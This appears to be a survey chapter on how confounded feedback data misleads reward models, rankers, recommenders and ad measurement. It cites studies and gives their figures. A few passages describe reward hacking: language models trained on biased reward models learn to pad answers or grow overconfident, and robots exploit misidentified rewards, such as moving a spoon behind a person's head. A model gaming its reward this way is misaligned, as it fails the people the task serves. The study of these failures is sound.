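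The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 pairs. At one extreme, the judge's aim matched the type of prompt half the time, as it would if prompts were handed out at random. At the other, it always matched, as in the original data. The reward models received the aim behind each vote but not the type of prompt. There were three designs:

- The *base* model takes the aim as an extra input alongside the text.
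- The *multihead* model first extracts features from the text without using the aim, then scores them with a separate output for each aim.
- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the features, and training changes the features to make it fail. This discourages the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut.

The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases for five of the six training sets.

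| Aim matches prompt in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| **70%** | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| **80%** | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| **90%** | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| **100%** | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With a complete tie, every model fell below 55%, not far above chance. On matched cases, the base model instead improved from 60.9% to 64.1% as the tie became complete, and the adversarial model improved from 66.3% to 68.4%. As in the first experiment, testing only on familiar cases would have hidden the problem.

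The adversarial model beat the base model by 4.6 points when aims matched prompts 80% of the time. Part of this gain has nothing to do with confounding, since the lead was already 3.7 points when aims and prompts were unrelated. The adversarial model's lead over the multihead model, which isolates the effect of the adversarial network, rose from 0.8 points to 2.7 between the same two conditions. The adversarial model also did slightly better with 10% mismatched votes than the base model did with 30%, so a better architecture can learn more from a few informative votes. It cannot replace those votes, since the multihead and adversarial models both did slightly worse than the base model when there were no mismatched votes.

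The experiment made the task easier in one respect than it would be in a chat service, which usually doesn't know its users' aims. The labels for mismatched cases were synthetic, so accuracy on those cases measures agreement with the synthetic labels, not with people's choices.

### Randomised pairs can still teach length

Randomly assigning prompts and answers to people would remove the correlation between people's aims and their prompts, but not the one between truthfulness and instruction-following, because that correlation is in the answers themselves.

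Suppose completeness adds 1 point to an answer's score in log-odds, and every extra 100 words subtracts 0.2. Suppose also that a chat assistant's complete answers are always 200 words longer than its incomplete ones. In a perfectly randomised test, a complete answer leads an incomplete one by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points and wins 65% of votes. But a reward model that gives completeness no weight and adds 0.3 points for every 100 words also predicts 65%. It rewards length even though people dislike long answers, so a language model trained on its scores would learn to pad its answers.

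Social scientists have the same difficulty when they test the effects of texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, although they want to know the effects of features inside them. In an example from *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026), social media posts with and without profanity may also differ in topic, so randomly assigning the posts to readers doesn't separate the effect of profanity from that of topic.

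Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, work out what such a comparison measures. If b is the effect of the feature of interest and c the effect of another feature that varies with it, a simple version of their result is

measured effect = b + c × (average gap in the other feature / average gap in the feature of interest)

In the example, this bundled effect is 1 + (−0.2) × 2 = 0.6, with length in hundreds of words. Athey and colleagues argue that it is the relevant effect for a platform deciding whether to steer its existing system towards a feature, since the rest of the bundle would change too. A reward model needs the separate effects, because the language model trained with it can change length without changing completeness.

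Length is a strong cue in real preference data. *BA-DPO* (2026) examines the preference dataset MultiPref, where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other in 59% of judgements. In those judgements, the longer answer won at odds of 2.7 to 1. Training a language model on the data with DPO made its answers 96 tokens longer. The odds alone don't show that people prefer length itself, since longer answers may contain more useful information.

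The way pairs are built can make the problem worse. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies datasets in which the same two models write every pair of answers. For pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, length alone was a trivial shortcut for telling the preferred answer from the rejected one. Pairs of Olmo 2 models lacked this shortcut, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, overlapping wording, exclamation marks and bold type as other cues.

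### Accurate reward models and failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had already shown how much damage a wrong feature can do in robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, using a known reward function to generate the preferences. They then trained one robot on each learned reward and another on the true one.

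| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaching a target** | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| **Feeding a person** | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| **Scratching an itch** | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In almost every example in the data for the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but behind the head the signed difference is negative, so the robot got a higher score by moving the spoon there than by feeding the person. All three reward models scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures.

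High accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data. A robot trained to maximise a score looks for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the data never covered. In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues greatly improved the robot's performance by removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles. They could identify those inputs because they knew the true reward, whereas nobody has a complete list of what is irrelevant in text.

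Choosing comparisons carefully may also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed simple grid worlds with misleading cues. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples while the agent moves. The water is calm when the agent stops at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere. Their method picks the comparisons expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most, and sorts all the examples into a single ranking. In a version with lava to avoid, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. Each method had only five runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

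### Texts assembled from random attributes

A more direct solution is to break the correlation when creating the texts. In the length example, the engineers could compare a long complete answer with a short complete one. The short answer would win 60% of votes, while the reward model wrongly predicts that the long one would win 65%. Enough votes on such pairs would reveal the error.

Market researchers do this systematically in *conjoint analysis*, where people choose between options whose attributes vary independently. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes software in which a language model writes a description for each combination of attributes. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) goes further by generating every possible combination of the chosen attributes of freelancers and projects, so these attributes are not correlated as they are on a real hiring platform. However,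 language models made the hiring judgements, partly because collecting that many from people would be too expensive.

The number of combinations of features grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of answer and more than 500,000 possible pairs of kinds. A random sample of combinations is enough if the features' effects add up, but Athey and colleagues point out that allowing for interactions among many features requires a large sample. Some combinations also make no sense, such as a one-word answer that completely explains a complicated subject.

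Researchers can instead randomise texts that already exist. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Fong and Grimmer in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of political candidates, randomly assigned from a set of 1,246 from Wikipedia. The texts were realistic, but their features kept their natural correlations. The Hong Kong experiment in the previous section fell between these designs. Its texts combined random passages, so researchers could separate the effects of different passages, but not the effects of topic, tone and length within each passage.

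A language model asked to write texts with a given attribute may change other attributes too. A request for a formal answer, for instance, may also produce a longer one. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing one feature that readers perceive from the effect of assigning a text a label, which may change other features as well. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* addresses this problem by changing how texts are sampled, so that the groups being compared no longer differ in other ways.

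### Training on edited pairs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting votes on pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create such pairs with a language model and add them to ordinary preference data. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy.
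2. It rewrites existing answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the winner.
3. The researchers attach an unrelated question to a pair of answers and label the pair a tie, since neither answers the question.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

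The ties are needed because edits have side effects. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the edited pair could teach the model to reward length. When the same two answers appear under an unrelated question, clarity no longer helps, and the tie teaches the model not to reward the extra length. This approach doesn't require a list of misleading cues.

The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that treats features unrelated to the prompt as spurious. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for models based on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly.

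| | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| **Difficult chat** | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| **Safety** | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| **Reasoning** | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| **Average** | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

With Bradley–Terry reward models, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to two points, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat. reWordBench rewrites RewardBench's examples without changing their meaning. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting, but its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the original examples, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Crome improved general accuracy more clearly than it reduced sensitivity to wording.

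Some of the gain may come from the editing model's knowledge of what makes a good answer. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor, and Crome still beat ordinary training by 85.2% to 80.6%. This shows that the method works with a weaker editor, though Gemma is still three times the size of the reward model. They also predict from theory that the error depends mainly on the number of qualities that matter and only weakly on the number of spurious features. They assume that edits are perfect and that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature, but the example of clarity and length contradicts the second assumption.

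Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the surface of an answer and leave its content alone. Simple rules remove formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the winning answer, and the researchers check how much its lead over the loser changes. They combine the average change in the lead with a penalty for reversing the preference to get a sensitivity score s, and weight the pair in training by

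weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

A pair whose winner depends heavily on presentation counts for as little as a tenth of a normal pair. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style and quality conflict, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Chance is 50%, so the smaller model improved only to chance level.

The full method recalculates the sensitivity scores throughout training. When Liu and colleagues instead calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. The model had not yet learned any shortcuts, so the scores reduced the weight of the wrong pairs.

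### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Correcting for length alone may lead a language model to exploit a different cue. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores, with and without a penalty for each token. With the penalty, answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

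Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the problem to another feature, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. The difference appears in the answers that the language model writes after training, which the test set doesn't contain. They therefore recommend using the corrected reward model to train the language model or select among its answers, then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to confirm success.

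This also limits what the results for Crome and DynaCF show, since most of them are accuracies on fixed tests. Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to pick the best of up to 32 answers. With 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better than the ordinary reward model's in 45% of comparisons and worse in 22%, and the rest were ties. This tests Crome on new answers, but picking from 32 answers optimises less strongly against a reward model than training does, and GPT-4's judgements may favour some of the same surface features.

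### What people choose in edited pairs

In most of these experiments, a formula, a rule or a language model supplied the new labels. Such experiments can show whether a reward model recovers a given preference from given data, but they can't show which features real people care about. If a researcher labels two answers a tie because they differ only in style, a model that learns to ignore style counts as a success even if people care about style.

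Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked people to compare pairs of edited answers. A language model rewrote answers to add one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then rewrote them again without the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair.

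Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, because people preferred lists about as often as the models did. Whether list formatting is a spurious cue therefore depends on what people want, which the experiment's designer cannot simply assume.

The researchers also looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and the models seem to have turned this slight imbalance into a strong preference.

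Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on new pairs in which only the losing answer had an added feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new pairs penalised both features, although the models had favoured lists no more than people did, and flattery less. Collecting new human votes on the edited pairs could have prevented this overcorrection, but would have cost more.

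Human votes on edited texts have limits too. The questions were single English sentences or short opinions, and the participants were paid to judge answers to questions they hadn't asked. The researchers also suspect that isolating a feature makes people notice it more than they would in ordinary answers. A test set in *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids edited texts. It uses 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will fail on these pairs, but the votes don't show why people preferred the shorter answers.

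## Logged data checked against annotations and randomised trials

Unlike in a controlled experiment, nobody knows the right answer for a real log. Researchers can train on the log in the ordinary way, then compare the result with evidence that doesn't depend on what the system showed, such as experts' judgements, ratings of randomly chosen items or a randomised trial. This evidence has its own flaws, so a mismatch does not always mean that the log was misleading.

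### Search clicks and expert labels

Most tests of bias correction in search use simulated clicks, because search engines seldom publish real ones. In *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), Zou, Mao and colleagues released records of 1.2 billion real search sessions on Baidu, China's largest search engine. The records are from April 2022 and include the results each user saw and clicked. For a separate sample of 7,008 queries, experts rated how well documents answered the query, from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect). The dataset contains 397,572 of these ratings, each decided by majority vote.

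Researchers can train a ranking model on the clicks and check whether it puts the documents that experts rated highly near the top. Position bias should not affect the ratings, because the experts had to judge every document they were given. The usual score is called discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. For the first ten results it is

DCG = Σ over ranks k from 1 to 10 of (2^rating − 1) / log₂(k + 1)

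A document rated 3 adds 7 points at rank 1 but only about 2 at rank 10, and a document rated 0 adds nothing.

Zou and colleagues compared four bias-correction methods with a language model trained on raw clicks. None of the four did significantly better overall, although one helped with common queries. Teams in later competitions got much higher scores on the same data, and some corrected for bias. But they also made other changes, such as ignoring very short visits to a page, and the winning teams had no reason to test what correction contributed.

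*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) found serious problems with the original comparison. Putting the documents in random order gives a DCG of about 6.69, higher than the score of every model in the original tests, corrected or not. For inverse propensity weighting, the original code took fixed propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users. Over 20% of the logged results were placeholders, such as a "what other people searched" box or an entry with only a dash for a title.

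Hager and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison. They removed the placeholders, trained their own language model to turn queries and documents into features, and estimated position bias from documents that had appeared at several ranks. They trained their ranking models on 1.8 million search sessions. The table gives the average DCG over five runs for three training objectives. The last, LambdaRank, gives more weight to the pairs of documents whose order most affects the quality of the ranking.

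| Training objective | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One document at a time** | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
| **The whole list at once** | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| **LambdaRank** | 8.23 | not tested | 8.22 |

Correction raised or lowered the score by about 0.1 at most. Some of the gains and some of the losses were statistically significant, and the effect varied with the features the models used. A better training objective raised the score from 7.55 to 8.23 without any correction.

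Correction did improve click prediction. The average negative logarithm of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.221 to between 0.213 and 0.215, and it also fell with the other two feature sets that Hager and colleagues tried.

No click-trained model did as well as BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with more weight for rare words. BM25 uses no clicks and scored 9.54. Hager and colleagues trained ranking models on clicks with the BM25 score as one of several inputs, and the best of these models scored 7.81.

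Correction had larger effects when applied during training of the language model itself. A two-tower model raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but weighting lowered it to 6.30. The best language model learned from whole lists without correction and scored 8.48. Only one language model was trained per method, because each took about 46 hours on four powerful processors, so chance may account for some of these differences.

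### Why correction may not have helped

The evidence is against the explanation that Baidu's users have little position bias. Hager and colleagues estimated the bias in four ways, three comparing identical documents at different ranks and one comparing similar documents. In all four estimates, users notice lower ranks much less often. Hager and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the bias can be identified from the data. However, Baidu did not move documents between ranks at random, and the researchers acknowledge that hidden influences probably caused much of the movement. All four estimates could therefore share the same error.

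The improvement in click prediction is weaker evidence for correction than it seems. The test clicks came from the same search engine as the training clicks, so a model can predict them better just by learning that lower ranks get fewer clicks, without getting better at estimating which documents are relevant.

Another explanation is that the experts judged very different documents from the ones users saw. Only 1.1% of the logged searches show more than ten results, whereas the experts' documents included the first 30 that Baidu's system retrieved for a query and every thirtieth one after that, down to rank 990. The experts rated 55% of the documents as bad. Few documents this poor appear in the click data, so a model trained on it may not have learned to recognise them, whereas BM25 can give a low score to any document that lacks the words of the query. The queries also differed, and only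 12.7% of the experts' queries appear in the training data. Correcting for position bias cannot fix this mismatch, which resembles the problem of answers the logging policy never gave.

Baidu's existing ranking system may also leave little room for improvement. Hager and colleagues noticed that the models with the best scores tended to agree with Baidu's original order. The simulations of two-tower models showed that a good existing system can also distort what a model learns if the model's assumptions about users' behaviour are wrong.

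Real users' behaviour is probably more complicated than the correction methods assume. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, tested several alternatives and were the first to train on the full Baidu dataset. Some of their models were cascade models, which assume that users read from the top and may stop after a click. On a smaller part of the data, where the models could learn from the text, the cascade models ranked documents about as well as the earlier models that learned from whole lists. A mixture of three simple models predicted clicks and matched the experts' ratings better than any of the three alone. These results suggest that a more realistic model of behaviour helps. But the earlier list-based models had done about as well without any correction, and models that predicted clicks better did not always rank documents better.

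Experts and users may also want different things. Baidu's guidelines reserved the top ratings for up-to-date documents, and the very highest for those that were also authoritative. A user may prefer a simpler page, or may have already seen the authoritative one. Users also don't click on good results when the summary on the results page answers their question. If clicks and expert ratings measure different things, a perfect correction for position bias could improve a model's estimate of what users would click without improving its score against expert ratings.

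The earlier test on a search engine for scientific articles avoided this problem by letting users judge the rankings, and there the weighted ranker beat the unweighted one. It's hard to say whether correction worked better there because users were the judges or because the site was so different. Collecting clicks on the queries and documents that Baidu's experts rated would help to answer this, since researchers could then see how often users and experts disagree.

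Researchers still test new methods on the Baidu data, but not always on the same part of it. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) uses a training set of the same size as the one in the 2024 re-analysis. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) uses 485,342 searches and leaves out any without a click in the top ten. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

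### Recommendations checked against randomly chosen items

Ratings of films, songs and products have a different bias, because people mostly rate things they chose. Suppose a listener would give 5 stars to 10 songs out of 100 and 2 stars to the rest, an average of 2.3. The listener rates all 10 favourites but only 10 of the others, so the average in the log is 3.5. A model that predicts 3.5 stars for a typical song looks accurate when tested on more ratings from the same log, but its predictions are on average 1.2 stars too high for songs chosen at random.

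Several public datasets therefore combine ordinary feedback with a second set of feedback on items that neither the user nor the recommendation system chose. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the first three in the table, and *KuaiRand* (2022) introduces the fourth.

| Dataset | Ordinary feedback | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| **Yahoo! R3** | 15,400 users, 1,000 songs | 5,400 of the users rated 10 random songs each |
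| **Coat** | 300 crowdworkers, 290 coats | Each rated 16 random coats |
| **KuaiRec** | 7,176 users, 10,728 videos | 1,411 users' reactions to nearly all of 3,327 videos |
| **KuaiRand** | Normal use of the video app Kuaishou | Random videos inserted into feeds for two weeks |

To test a correction method, researchers train one model on the ordinary feedback and another with the correction applied, then compare their predictions on the independent set. This is better than testing against expert labels in one respect, because the same kind of people supply both the training data and the test answers. A correction that improves predictions only on further ratings from the ordinary log may just be good at predicting what people choose to rate.

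The random sets are small, however. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* warns that 10 or 16 random items may not capture the range of a person's interests, so the results can be noisy. If a listener likes 5% of songs, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten random songs include none of them. When that happens, the test can't show whether a recommendation system would have put a favourite song first. Coat has only 4,800 random ratings. If a model correctly predicts whether people like an item 70% of the time, sampling error alone gives a margin of about ±1.3 percentage points, even if the ratings are independent of one another. The margin for Yahoo! R3's 54,000 ratings is about ±0.4 points.

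KuaiRec reduces this noise by recording almost every combination of user and video in its test set, about 4.7 million. With so few gaps, the system's usual way of choosing videos would have little effect on the data. But the results apply only to those users and videos, and other people might respond differently.

People's responses also depend on the situation. A person asked to rate ten random songs may pay more attention than someone with music on in the background. KuaiRand avoids this difference because Kuaishou inserted random videos into users' feeds without their knowledge. It did this millions of times, and users could watch or skip the videos like any others. The normal recommendation system still chose the surrounding videos, which may have influenced how people reacted to the random ones.

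A good average score on random items also doesn't guarantee good recommendations. A sensible system would never suggest most of these items, so a model can score well by identifying poor matches, even if it can't predict which of the few good matches a person would like best. The random set is a fair sample of the whole catalogue, but a recommendation system shows only a small part of it. To test accuracy on that part directly, researchers would need to choose randomly among the system's leading candidates.

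### Advertising logs checked against randomised trials

Advertising platforms record who saw an advertisement and who later bought the product. People who saw it differ from people who didn't. They tend to be more active online, the platform aims advertisements at likely buyers, and rival advertisers bid more for some people than for others. An analyst estimating an advertisement's effect has to correct for these differences.

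Facebook's trials provide a benchmark. The platform randomly divides an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who can see the advertisement, and a control group, who cannot. Whenever the advertisement wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. The control group therefore sees what everyone would have seen without the campaign.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, describe a trial for a retailer with 25.5 million users. In the test group, 0.045% bought something, compared with 0.033% in the control group. The researchers multiplied all the rates by a constant to disguise the true values, which does not affect the comparison. Only 37% of the test group saw the advertisement, so its effect on those users was the 0.012-point difference between the groups divided by 0.37, or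 about 0.033 percentage points. Users who saw it bought at a rate of 0.079%, so without it their rate would have been about 0.046%. The advertisement's *lift*, the increase relative to the rate without it, was 73%.

Without a control group, an analyst could only compare people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't. Those who didn't see it bought at a rate of 0.025%, so the apparent lift would be 216%. To find out whether statistical correction could bring such estimates into line with the trial results, Gordon and colleagues estimated the lift in 15 trials from 2015 using only the test groups. Each trial had between 2 million and 140 million users.

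Information about the users was added in four stages. The first was profile data, such as age, type of phone and number of friends. The second added about 40 census variables for the user's area, and the third added recent activity on Facebook. The last added a score summarising thousands of behavioural variables, which Facebook uses to find people who resemble an advertiser's desired customers. The correction methods included matching people with similar propensities, predicting purchases by regression, and doubly robust combinations of the two.

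For the retailer, grouping users by propensity gave a lift of about 140% with the first three kinds of information and 99% with all four. Adding a regression within each group brought the estimate down to 74%, almost exactly the trial's result. In an online shop's trial, the true lift was 2.4%, and the closest estimate from any method was 1,306%. A third trial also found a lift of 2.4%, but most methods estimated that the advertisement had reduced purchases by around 10%. In half of the trials, every method's estimate of the lift in purchases was off by a factor of three.

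In all 15 trials, including those with huge errors, matching produced groups of people who had and hadn't seen the advertisement with very similar recorded traits. Analysts often use this similarity to check whether a correction has worked, but it doesn't show whether the groups are also similar in traits missing from the log. Gordon and colleagues also calculated how informative a missing trait would have to be to explain the errors. In some trials, it would have to be more informative than all the recorded information combined.

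Fifteen trials might have been an unlucky selection, so Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, later examined 563 large experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States from late 2019 to early 2020. Some experiments tested several versions of a campaign, giving 663 comparisons between a test and a control group. Most experiments measured more than one outcome, such as viewing a page and buying a product, so there were 1,673 results to check.

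The analysts had over 5,000 features for each user, including interests, earlier purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They used deep learning to estimate each user's propensity to see the advertisement. One method grouped users by propensity, as in the earlier study. The other, double machine learning, also predicted the outcome and combined the two predictions into a doubly robust estimate. It applied each model only to users outside that model's training data.

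| Outcome | Median lift in trials | Grouping by propensity | Double machine learning | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early steps, such as viewing a page** | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| **Middle steps, such as filling a basket** | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| **Final steps, such as buying** | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

The typical error is larger than the gap between the medians because some estimates were far too high and others far too low. Estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the trial in 75% of the 1,673 results, and those from grouping by propensity differed significantly in 89%.

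In roughly four cases out of five, both correction methods came closer to the trial result than a plain comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the advertisement. Double machine learning removed at least 80% of the bias for about a fifth of the early outcomes and two fifths of the middle ones. But an advertiser without a trial can't tell whether its campaign is one of these cases.

Gordon and colleagues blame missing data. Facebook decides which advertisement to show in a separate auction each time, using constantly updated predictions, and it doesn't keep all the information from each auction. The 5,000 features mostly describe a user before the campaign, so they can't fully explain decisions made during it. Lack of overlap is probably not the main problem, because two similar people can differ in whether they see an advertisement. One of them may happen to visit Facebook that day,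 stop scrolling sooner or arrive after the advertiser has spent its daily budget.

The trials are also an imperfect benchmark. About 30% of their results were not significantly different from zero, so part of the disagreement comes from noise in the trials. Percentage errors are misleading when the true lift is tiny, so the table gives errors in points. The trials also cover only large campaigns by advertisers who chose to run an experiment. These limits could not plausibly account for typical errors of 57 to 115 points.

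### When the logs came close

Rich data made a clear difference in a few trials, including the retailer's. In another of the 15 trials, the true lift in purchases was 30%, and the best estimates that used Facebook's similarity score were around 50%, close enough that chance could explain the gap. By contrast, the online shop with the error of over 1,000 points had shown its advertisement to only 6.6% of the test group. Gordon and colleagues suspect this gave Facebook's targeting system much more freedom to pick out the people most likely to buy.

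In the larger analysis, both methods had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were also smaller when few people would have bought the product anyway, since there was less existing demand to mistake for an effect of the advertisement. Having more people who had not seen the advertisement generally helped too, because it gave the methods a wider choice of similar people for comparison. Even under favourable conditions, the average errors remained large.

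One approach did closely match a trial's result. As Gordon and colleagues describe it, Tunuguntla (2021) estimated the effect of an advertiser's bid rather than the effect of seeing the advertisement. Whether a person sees an advertisement depends on rival bids and the platform's private calculations, but an advertiser knows how it chose its own bids. Tunuguntla built a bidding system that recorded the details of every request, then used these records to predict what would have happened if the bid had been zero. The important difference was that the system kept a complete record of how it made its choices. Large platforms often don't keep such records because they would take up an enormous amount of storage.

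Research on job training had a similar debate earlier. In 1986, LaLonde compared statistical estimates of a training programme's benefits with the results of a randomised experiment and found that many of the estimates were wrong. In 2015, Imbens reproduced the experimental result from the same data using better methods. Gordon and colleagues think advertising may be a harder case because an algorithm chooses who sees an ad using detailed records of people's behaviour. A chat service or shop that personalises what it shows people may have the same difficulty.

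### Combining a small experiment with a large log

A company that can randomise only a small part of its service may still want to use its log, which is much larger. Suppose the log gives an estimate with a bias of size b and almost no random error, while a small experiment gives an unbiased estimate with standard error s. If the analyst gives the log a weight of w and the experiment a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is

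w²b² + (1 − w)²s²

which is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + b²)

In the earlier chat assistant example, approval of detailed answers in the log was 16 points above the true rate of 60%. If the company randomly gives detailed answers to 100 users, the experiment's standard error is 4.9 points, and the best weight for the log is only 9%. The log then adds almost nothing, since combining the two estimates reduces the typical error only from 4.9 points to 4.7. If the log's bias were only 2 points, its best weight would be 86% and the typical error would fall to 1.9 points. Nobody knows the bias b in advance. The gap between the two estimates gives some idea of it, but only a rough one when the experiment is small.

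The log becomes more useful if the company has many similar questions to answer and the bias follows a pattern. Suppose that in every campaign with a trial, the log-based estimate of extra purchases is twice the trial's estimate. If the log-based estimate for a campaign without a trial is 300, then 150 is a reasonable prediction. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) developed a more flexible version of this idea in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*. They used 2,226 trials at Meta, Facebook's parent company, to train a model that predicts a campaign's true effect from its features, even if the campaign had no trial.

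The features include the budget, the industry, and figures available only after a campaign ends, such as how many people clicked and then bought something. An analyst correcting for confounding within one campaign would have to avoid these later figures, because the advertisement influences them. The model can use them because the trials have already measured the true effects, and it only needs to predict those effects. Even a confounded figure is useful if it is confounded in much the same way across campaigns.

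On campaigns outside its training data, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra purchases and other results per dollar. The industry's usual method, which credits a purchase to the last advertisement the buyer clicked in the previous seven days, explained 19%. Gordon and colleagues also compared decisions about whether a campaign had been worthwhile. Advertisers using the model would decide differently than they would with a trial for 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for the usual method. The difference between the methods is smaller here because a rough estimate is often good enough for a yes-or-no decision.

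The method still needs many trials. The model explained only 37% of the variation when trained on 50 trials, 72% with 400 and 81% with 1,600. The same users supplied both the features and the measured effects, so random fluctuations in one could also appear in the other and make the model look more accurate than it is. Gordon and colleagues think this is unlikely to have changed the results much.

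The model also did worse on unfamiliar campaigns. It explained 87% of the variation for new campaigns by advertisers in its training data, but 72% for new advertisers. Leaving all travel companies out of the training data reduced its score for them by 25 percentage points, and predicting across different years reduced its score by about 21 points. Leaving out campaigns aimed at new customers reduced it by less than one point. A company that relies on such a model would therefore need to keep running trials on a representative sample of campaigns, especially when its customers or targeting system change.

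## Randomised comparisons in search, advertising and headlines

A randomised trial that shows each user only one option can take weeks, because it needs many clicks or purchases in each group to detect a small difference. Search engines, advertising platforms and news sites therefore also compare options on the same results page, in the same advertisement or above the same article. Some also train models on the data from these comparisons.

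### Interleaving two rankings

*Interleaving*, which Joachims and colleagues used to compare their rankers, merges two search engines' results into a single list and credits each click to the engine that supplied the result. The *team-draft* version builds the list in rounds, the way captains pick teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which engine goes first, and each engine then adds its highest-ranked result that isn't already on the list.

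Suppose engine 1 ranks four pages in the order P, Q, R, S, and engine 2 ranks Q, T, P, U.

| Round | Coin toss | First pick | Second pick | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Engine 1 | P, for engine 1 | Q, for engine 2 | P, Q |
| **2** | Engine 2 | T, for engine 2 | R, for engine 1 | P, Q, T, R |

If a user clicks Q and T, engine 2 wins the search by two clicks to none. Q counts for engine 2 because engine 2 put it on the list, even though engine 1 also ranked it highly. The coin tosses give both engines an equal chance of the higher place in each round, so users who click without regard to relevance favour neither engine.

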